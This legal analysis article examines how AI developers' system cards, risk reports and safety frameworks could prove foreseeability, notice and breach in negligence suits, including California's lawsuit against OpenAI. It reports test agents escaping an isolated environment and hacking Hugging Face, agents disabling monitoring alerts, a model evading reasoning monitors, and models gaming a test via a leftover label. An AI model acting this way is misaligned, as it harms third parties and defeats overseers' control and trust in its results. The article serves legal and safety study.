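# AI developers' risk assessments and safety frameworks as evidence of foreseeability and standard of care

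## Negligence law and the documents AI developers publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test new models for dangerous abilities and publish much of what they find. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also publish policies on what they will do once a model becomes that capable. If a catastrophe follows, the people it injures may sue. In the United States, their most general claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care when it owed a duty of care. The developer's own publications would then become evidence, though how much they would prove is unsettled. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung found little if any case law on the liability of companies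 that develop general-purpose models. Each of the fifty states also has its own tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence.

### What the developers publish

A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model, describing the model's risks, safeguards and tested capabilities. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with results from outside testers. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them.

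Developers also publish capability findings outside the cards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model had reached the highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy. Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months, which give its overall judgment of the danger from all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. The dates of these publications matter in a lawsuit because they help to establish what the company knew and when.

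A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. In addition to the older framework it drew up for itself, OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second one to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

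Safety frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and it must have strong protections against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. A model is "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee.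 OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer and opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, so a court would have to determine which one was in force when the company made the disputed decision.

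Senior people approve these documents, which makes it hard for a company to argue later that its leaders did not know about the risks. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a Risk Report, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it, and the board receives it. The companies also hold fuller versions than the ones they publish. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's advisory group reviews internal reports on capabilities and on safeguards before a release. A claimant could demand these internal documents in a lawsuit as well.

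### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant must show each to be more likely true than not.

Duty is usually easy to establish. Under the general rule, everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and California has codified a version of this rule in its Civil Code. But Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a person ordinarily has no duty to stop third parties from doing harm unless, for instance, that person has actively increased the danger. Most of the catastrophes that developers write about involve a third party, such as a terrorist or a hacker, so a developer may contest a duty that would go unchallenged in an ordinary accident case.

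Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's circumstances. A jury normally decides whether a breach occurred.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that it was not too remote from that carelessness. On the "but for" part, a developer can reply that no extra safeguard would have stopped the attack, or that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The documents may be less useful to a claimant here than they seem. They often measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person to cause harm, and uplift depends on the baseline used. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021. A court would want to know what the attacker could have done without the model in the year of the attack,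 perhaps with a rival's model, and a finding that the model crossed the threshold does not show this.

Finally, damage means an actual injury, usually to a person's body or to property. A pathogen release would clearly satisfy this element. But Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, so a cyberattack that shut down thousands of businesses without physical damage might leave many of them with no negligence claim, even if the developer had clearly predicted it.

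### Foreseeability, three times over

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Published warnings bear more directly on foreseeability than on any other element of the law. Foreseeability is relevant to duty, breach and the limits of causation. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, traced these three roles through the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement is not binding by itself, but state courts often adopt parts of it.

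Courts disagree about whether foreseeability is part of duty. Some hold that a defendant owes no duty to a victim whose injury nobody could have foreseen. The Restatement disapproves of this approach, on the grounds that foreseeability belongs to breach, which is for the jury, and that judges who treat it as part of duty take the decision away from the jury. Iowa's supreme court has followed the Restatement; other states have not. Where foreseeability is part of duty, a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable can dismiss the case before trial, and a system card that describes that harm may prevent the dismissal. In a state that follows the Restatement, the same card goes to the jury as evidence of carelessness.

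When jurors decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care, they weigh only the foreseeable risks. They must assess the danger as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand.

Foreseeability also matters to what the Restatement calls the scope of liability and most courts still call proximate cause. Under § 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. The father is not liable for the bruised foot, because what made his conduct careless was the risk that the gun would go off. Zipursky points out that the accident was still foreseeable, so a test of foreseeability alone would give a different answer. The drafters regarded the two tests as essentially consistent in negligence cases but preferred their own as clearer,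 because a foreseeability test leaves it uncertain what must be foreseen, by whom and when. If a developer skimped on biological safeguards and a thief used its model to empty bank accounts, the published warnings about pathogens would not bring that loss within the scope of liability. The claimant would have to show a separate failing in the developer's safeguards against cyber misuse. However, the exact route of the injury need not have been predictable, as long as its general nature was.

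### Likelihood, severity and burden

Section 3 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, sets out the test for breach. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct would cause harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of the precautions that would have removed or reduced the risk.

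The factors go back to a sunken barge. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a tug's crew had badly secured the lines of the *Anna C*, moored in New York Harbor, and the barge drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have saved it, but the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody aboard noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables and put them into algebra. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

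B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. The precaution in question is always a particular one that the defendant did not take, or, in the words of Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, the "shoulda done." In a crowded wartime harbor, in working hours, keeping someone aboard was worth the trouble, and the court reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

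OpenAI's framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose that leaving out a certain filter adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that causes $200 billion in losses. P × L is then $2 million, and under the formula a developer should have added the filter if the burden of doing so, B, was less than that. B would include more than engineering costs, since a filter that blocks terrorists may also block vaccine researchers.

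The documents contain a good deal of information about the severity of potential harm (L). They also contain some about the burden of precautions (B), because they describe safeguards the developer thought practicable. The probability of harm (P) is harder to get from them, because a capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to do it. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to the jury's task, since the company undertakes to explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But that judgment covers the models as a whole, while a jury would consider one missing precaution.

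### Actual and constructive notice

A defendant has actual notice of a danger if it knew of it, and constructive notice if it should have known. Either can support a finding of negligence. In Zipursky's account of § 3, a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it, as long as a reasonable person would have, and reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out. A developer therefore gains little by not testing. If competitors' system cards warn of a danger in models of similar ability, a claimant can cite them to argue that the developer should have known of it.

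A developer's own card is evidence of actual notice, which is more damaging than evidence that the developer should have known of a risk. The claimant no longer has to argue about what a reasonable company would have discovered, and may be able to seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and require conscious disregard of others' safety or worse. Fathom, an advocacy group, notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the court let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's developers were aware of its inherent risks. The court considered only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true. It is also unclear how specific the knowledge must be, since a company can know that its model understands virology without knowing that its filters have a particular hole.

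### Product liability

A claimant may also sue over a defective product, in principle without having to show that the maker was careless. However, van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern law as a mix of strict and negligence-like rules, and they doubt that most courts would treat software on its own as a product. The documents matter in these claims too, because many courts judge a design by risk-utility balancing, which weighs its dangers against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, and because makers have a duty to warn of dangers they knew or should have known about.

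### Three questions, and who disagrees about them

The documents raise three questions that are easy to confuse and can have different answers: whether they prove that the developer had notice of the danger, whether they help to set the standard of care, and whether breaking a framework proves breach. A developer can know of a danger without being negligent if it takes every reasonable precaution. It may also break a rule of its own that was trivial or stricter than the law. For example, Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that it finished one round of tests three days late under the first version of its policy. A developer that followed every line of a weak framework could still be negligent.

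Claimants argue that the developer knew of the danger, acknowledged it in its published documents, and released the model with too little protection. Developers reply that a warning about what a model might do shows caution and is not an admission that an attack was likely or that the safeguards were poor. A third view is that the documents are evidence of what reasonable care required, but are not conclusive for either side, and that a jury should weigh them with the other evidence.

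## What developers have written about biological and cyber risk

From May 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a series of warnings about their own models. In most of the biological warnings, the company wrote that it could not exclude a dangerous ability and was adding safeguards in case the model had it. OpenAI's first cyber warnings were also precautionary, but in September 2026 the company declared that a model had reached the top level in its safety framework. In court, a statement that a model can do something is much better evidence of knowledge than a statement that the company is unsure.

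### Biology: safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that its baseline protections were enough but acknowledged that models in the near future might need more. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them, and that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold for ASL-3.

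The framework then in force required Anthropic to apply the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. But Anthropic also described its decision to apply the standard to Opus 4 as proactive, which the policy allowed. Whether the decision was required or proactive, the company had not found that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. A claimant could still show that Anthropic foresaw the danger. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its coming models faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold", and it accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked customers to prepare.

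In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biology soon. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and classified it as High. OpenAI's framework defines that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It explained that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could push a model past it even if no single gain looked important.

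Fortune (2025) omitted that qualification when it told its readers that the High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had defined the level that way but had avoided asserting that the model met the definition. Jurors who saw the label without OpenAI's qualification could make the same mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that specializes in nuclear and biological security, read the classification differently and, in *Risky Business*, praised OpenAI for choosing the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk".

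Precautionary classification soon became common. OpenAI decided to treat a GPT-5 model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and later did the same with its coding models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that multiple companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A precautionary classification therefore shows that a company took the possibility of danger seriously, but not that anyone had found the model to be dangerous.

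### What the testers of ChatGPT agent found

The ChatGPT agent card also contains test results, which are more informative than the label. Most of the outside specialists worked with a "helpful-only" version, which, unlike the public version, does not refuse dangerous requests.

Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity were each asked to spend three to five hours with the model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They saw "substantial potential" for the model to raise users' abilities, particularly those of graduate students and of researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. The model also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

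Eight members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran a separate assessment. On ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually failed, which biased the comparison against o3. Two of the group's virologists then spent about ten hours probing the agent. They found that it was better than earlier models at combining parts of a complex request, and that this offered "a clearer pathway to potential harm".

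A third group, from the firm Signature Science, examined whether the model could help design a new biological threat, a capability closer to OpenAI's "Critical" level. They found that it summarised published work effectively but gave no significant uplift over existing resources in designing novel, feasible and dangerous threats.

In a lawsuit, a claimant would quote the seven experts and OpenAI would quote Signature Science. The two findings are compatible, since one is mainly about help with existing knowledge and the other is about invention. However, neither group measured uplift directly, which would take a controlled trial comparing what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with ordinary resources. The experts instead judged the model's answers and estimated how much they would help. Their estimates are useful evidence that informed people were worried in July 2025,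 but weak evidence of how much more a real attacker could do with the model.

### Cyber: from forecast to finding

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent could not complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer's network, even with hints, and placed it below the High cyber threshold. OpenAI later wrote in its card for the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future", and it repeated the forecast in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

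OpenAI first classified a model as High for cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). This classification was also precautionary, and OpenAI again wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted that caveat in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI could argue that this was shorthand for the classification in the card. A claimant could answer that the post shows what the head of the company believed.

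Within a month, OpenAI became more certain that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that level, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, described "growing risks" from more capable systems, citing Astra and the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 1, OpenAI said it believed Astra had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach that level. The public record of what OpenAI knew about Astra's cyber capability therefore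 begins 27 days before the release.

The table sorts these statements from the strongest evidence of danger to the weakest.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" (OpenAI, September 2026) | The model had the ability, given the right tools and access |
| We cannot rule it out | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, August 2026) | Testing had left a real possibility open |
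| We treat it as if | "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" (OpenAI, July 2025) | Too little to be sure either way; the phrase describes a decision and not a degree of belief |
| We found no significant uplift | "did not find significant uplift" in designing new threats (OpenAI, July 2025) | Testers saw little added danger on one kind of task |

The forecasts do not fit neatly into this order, because they are evidence that the company expected the ability to appear in a model other than the one it was releasing. General policy papers do not fit neatly either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states without hedging that AI's cyber capabilities "can also help malicious actors steal credentials, exploit vulnerabilities, and accelerate attacks". This is good evidence that OpenAI anticipated this type of harm, but poor evidence of what it knew about any one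 model.

### The tests behind the Astra finding

A model is Critical for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's main evidence came from laboratory tests in which its own security experts had Astra attack widely used software. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web, the targets' source code and up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy of the browser they had tested lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break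 into that release. Its attack on the core of an operating system took less than 12 hours.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI had to judge whether the successes covered "many" systems. A defendant that later tried to play down the finding could cite Irregular's results, but it would also have to explain why it had published the opposite conclusion.

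Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data. It then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol. OpenAI also noted that the benchmark results it published on September 1 reflected Astra as offered under a restricted access programme, not as most customers would receive it. The results therefore show what Astra can do at full strength, but what an ordinary customer could get from it depends on the safeguards.

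### A second look at biology

In the introduction to the Astra card's capability findings, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level for biology, which reads as a finding. But a few paragraphs later it concluded that the model should "be precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion.

The results partly explain the hesitation. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. It calculated each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer.

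| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

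OpenAI counted three of the four tests as passed, but on the raw scores Astra passed only two. The adjustment makes sense for a company trying not to underestimate its model, since a refusal can hide knowledge that an attacker might extract. It also makes the 90% an upper limit, so it would be wrong to tell a jury that Astra answered 90% of those questions correctly. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative and was considering dropping them. Even the virology test, on which Astra far outscored the 36 experts' average of 22.1%, was a written exam and did not measure whether a novice with Astra could do the laboratory work.

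SecureBio tested Astra as well. The model set records on two virology tests, came close to Sol on a third test and did worse than Sol on a fourth. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a task about getting round a biosecurity control, though SecureBio's reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four further tests, three of them new, and Astra fell short of the threshold in all four. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and set those for the new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to look for. The finding that Astra is below Critical in biology therefore rests on newer and less settled measures than the cyber finding. OpenAI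 cautioned that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do.

### What the developers claim for their safeguards

In addition to a developer's warnings, a jury would want to know what the company believed about its safeguards. Developers sometimes describe these in bolder language than they use for the risks. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".

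The published measurements do not prove a claim as strong as "cannot". When specialists with relevant doctorates tried to extract dangerous help, the model's training alone produced a safe answer to 87.9% of their prompts. A second model, which checks answers before the user sees them, caught about 84% of what it should have caught in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The chance of getting past both layers is lower than the chance of getting past either one. OpenAI also allowed for failure, but it expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use and claimed that it would detect the misuse before severe harm occurred. A claimant would look in the company's internal report for any evidence for that expectation.

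Anthropic promised less for Opus 4. It mainly aimed to prevent "universal jailbreaks", methods that consistently defeat a model's protections and extract long chains of weapons information. It said that the ASL-3 measures did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts, and that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks. In a separate list of its safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that it lets some users have models without the filters' restrictions. If an attack exploited one of these gaps, Anthropic could say that it had never promised to close it, but the same passages would show that the company knew about the gap.

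OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. But the company also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Some of its monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade them when OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI therefore knew of a specific weakness in a specific safeguard, which would support a claim for punitive damages better than a general warning about hackers would. In OpenAI's favour, the company found the weakness by looking for it, published it, and reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

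OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in the four weeks after release. On September 9, for example, it expanded the passage on the limits of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A court interested in what OpenAI disclosed at launch would need the September 3 version.

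### What the frameworks promise, and how the promises have moved

The promises in the two companies' frameworks have changed in different directions, with Anthropic's becoming softer. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was "required to implement" stronger protections even when it was unsure that a model needed them, but it now calls its policy voluntary. A claimant would generally prefer the older wording.

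OpenAI has been adding commitments while it rewrites its main framework. In May 2026 the company said the framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". That wording would help OpenAI argue that it can break an internal rule without breaking the law.

One of the strictest promises in OpenAI's framework is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra showed that it is unclear whether this promise takes effect when OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level or only when it believes a model has reached it. On August 7, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. OpenAI said the new requirements were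 in place by then. That may well satisfy the promise, but the dates alone do not show whether the safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further than earlier statements. It says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Ideally, it says, the documents would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it would be hard to hold the company to them as a present commitment. The statement that documentation should be required is more useful to a claimant, because it gives a leading developer's own view of what careful training now involves.

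OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, for internal use and for public release. OpenAI trains models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research work, a system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese-language article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Lawyers could check commitments like these against computer logs, whereas they would need expert witnesses to argue over whether a risk was "sufficiently" minimised. But the isolation and the 35-second limit guard against research models that escape their controls. They would matter little in a suit over a terrorist or hacker who misused a released model, which would depend on the vaguer promise to minimise risk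 "sufficiently".

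## The claimants' case: the developer knew and said so

Claimants want to use a developer's publications to prove fault as well as knowledge. They argue that a company cannot call a harm unforeseeable if it measured the dangerous ability, named the harm, wrote down the precaution and then went ahead without it. They also argue that the company cannot easily call the precaution unreasonable, because it chose that precaution itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, put the idea plainly when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, saying, "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

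A system card is usually the claimant's best evidence of knowledge, and it is much harder to dismiss than a newspaper article about the dangers of AI in general. The developer's safety framework helps prove breach. A claimant would normally need expert witnesses to show that the missing precaution in Hand's formula was practicable, but a developer whose own policy called for the precaution has in effect already said that it was. The claimant would still have to show that the developer left it out, though internal logs and emails might be enough. Jurors who accepted this evidence would see a company that disregarded its own policy, which would also help support a claim for punitive damages.

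The argument is much weaker if the developer followed its framework. The claimant must then show, largely from other evidence, that the framework was too weak. Even a claimant with clear proof that the developer ignored its own policy must still prove that this caused the harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased, "even more capable" model (City & State PA, 2026). The models ran as agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. The company said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

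Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of California's lawsuit reports that about 700 agents attacked, out of some 1,200 that had used a message board. The attacking agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

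This is an easier case for claimants than the ones developers usually write about. No terrorist or hacker came between OpenAI and the victim, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no duty to control a stranger. Because the agents were still in testing, the relevant precautions were containment and monitoring, not the filters on OpenAI's public products. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly describes the experimental model as "released". A claimant who made the same mistake might accuse OpenAI of breaking the wrong part of its framework, since some of its safeguards apply only before a release.

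Three lawsuits filed in 2026 make versions of the claimants' argument. Florida sued before the attack, and the other two plaintiffs rely on it.

| Suit | Filed | Legal claims | What the plaintiffs want |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | June 1, Highlands County, Florida | Negligence, gross negligence and eight other counts | Damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, an injunction |
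| *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* | November 12, San Francisco | Unfair competition | An injunction |
| *California v. OpenAI* | November 16, San Francisco | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court-ordered changes, surrender of profits, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation |

### California v. OpenAI

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Those words would fit a negligence claim, but he is suing under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which is broadly an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Neither claim requires him to prove duty, breach, causation and damage for a particular victim. He uses foreseeability to support his allegations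 that OpenAI acted knowingly, that its assurances were misleading and that the danger will continue unless a judge intervenes. California could therefore win without any court deciding whether OpenAI met the standard of care. A business that the agents had damaged could use much of Bonta's evidence in a negligence suit, but it would have to prove all four elements.

Bonta first alleges that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The more recent warnings are more useful to him. By July 2026, OpenAI had been treating at least one of its models as High for cybersecurity for five months. However, many of OpenAI's warnings were about people who might use a model as a tool, whereas in July the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Bonta addresses this gap by also alleging that OpenAI was "well aware" its models can take "destructive, deceptive,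 and adversarial actions" to complete a task. If he can prove that from documents written before July, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack was a different kind of harm from the one it had predicted.

Bonta then alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments strong enough to stop the models from breaking out. He uses these assurances mainly to argue that they deceived people. In a negligence case, the same statements would show that OpenAI knew what precautions such tests needed.

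Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections in its public models when it experiments on them. Developers have a good reason to do this, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. But removing refusals makes strong containment more important, so the strength of the allegation depends on Bonta's evidence about the sandbox.

Some of that evidence concerns the weeks before the attack, when, according to Bonta, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Missed signs would give a negligence claimant evidence of constructive notice, while ignored signs would be evidence of actual notice and could support punitive damages.

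The allegation closest to the claimants' full argument is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". More specifically, Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI did not put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. California could then point to a precaution that OpenAI had written down but not taken. A firm requirement to monitor every test of this kind would help California far more than a passage that offers monitoring as one possible safeguard. Bonta would also have to show that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of what the framework called for. The company's failure to notice the attack for days is strong but not conclusive evidence of that, since even a well-designed monitor can fail.

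Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When those incidents happened matters more than how many there were. Each one before the attack would have been a sign that containment was failing, and dozens of them would make it difficult to dispute that the attack was "entirely foreseeable." Any that came later cannot show what OpenAI should have expected in July, though they would support Bonta's request for court-ordered changes. What OpenAI counted as a loss of control also matters, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website gives less warning than one that breaks into somebody's database.

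Bonta also cites two publications from the autumn, which have the same timing problem. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither publication proves what OpenAI knew in July, but both would be powerful evidence of notice if a similar attack happened now.

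Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Reasonable care depends on conduct, not motive, so this would matter mainly to a jury deciding on punitive damages. He also quotes current and former employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning is evidence of what people inside the company feared, but unlike a system card, it is not a statement the company adopted as its own.

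A comparison with other developers could help either side. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written prompts to restrain them. If so, OpenAI could point to industry custom (what firms in a trade usually do), which courts admit as evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI's spokesperson has said that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That claim may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

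OpenAI has disclosed the attack and the methods its agents used. Whether it broke its own policies or misled anyone is still in dispute. Bonta says he lacks much of the evidence. He served a subpoena on September 30 and complains that OpenAI has answered his demands with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The internal incident records would probably settle more than any published document, because they would show what staff saw in the weeks before the attack and what they did about it.

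### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

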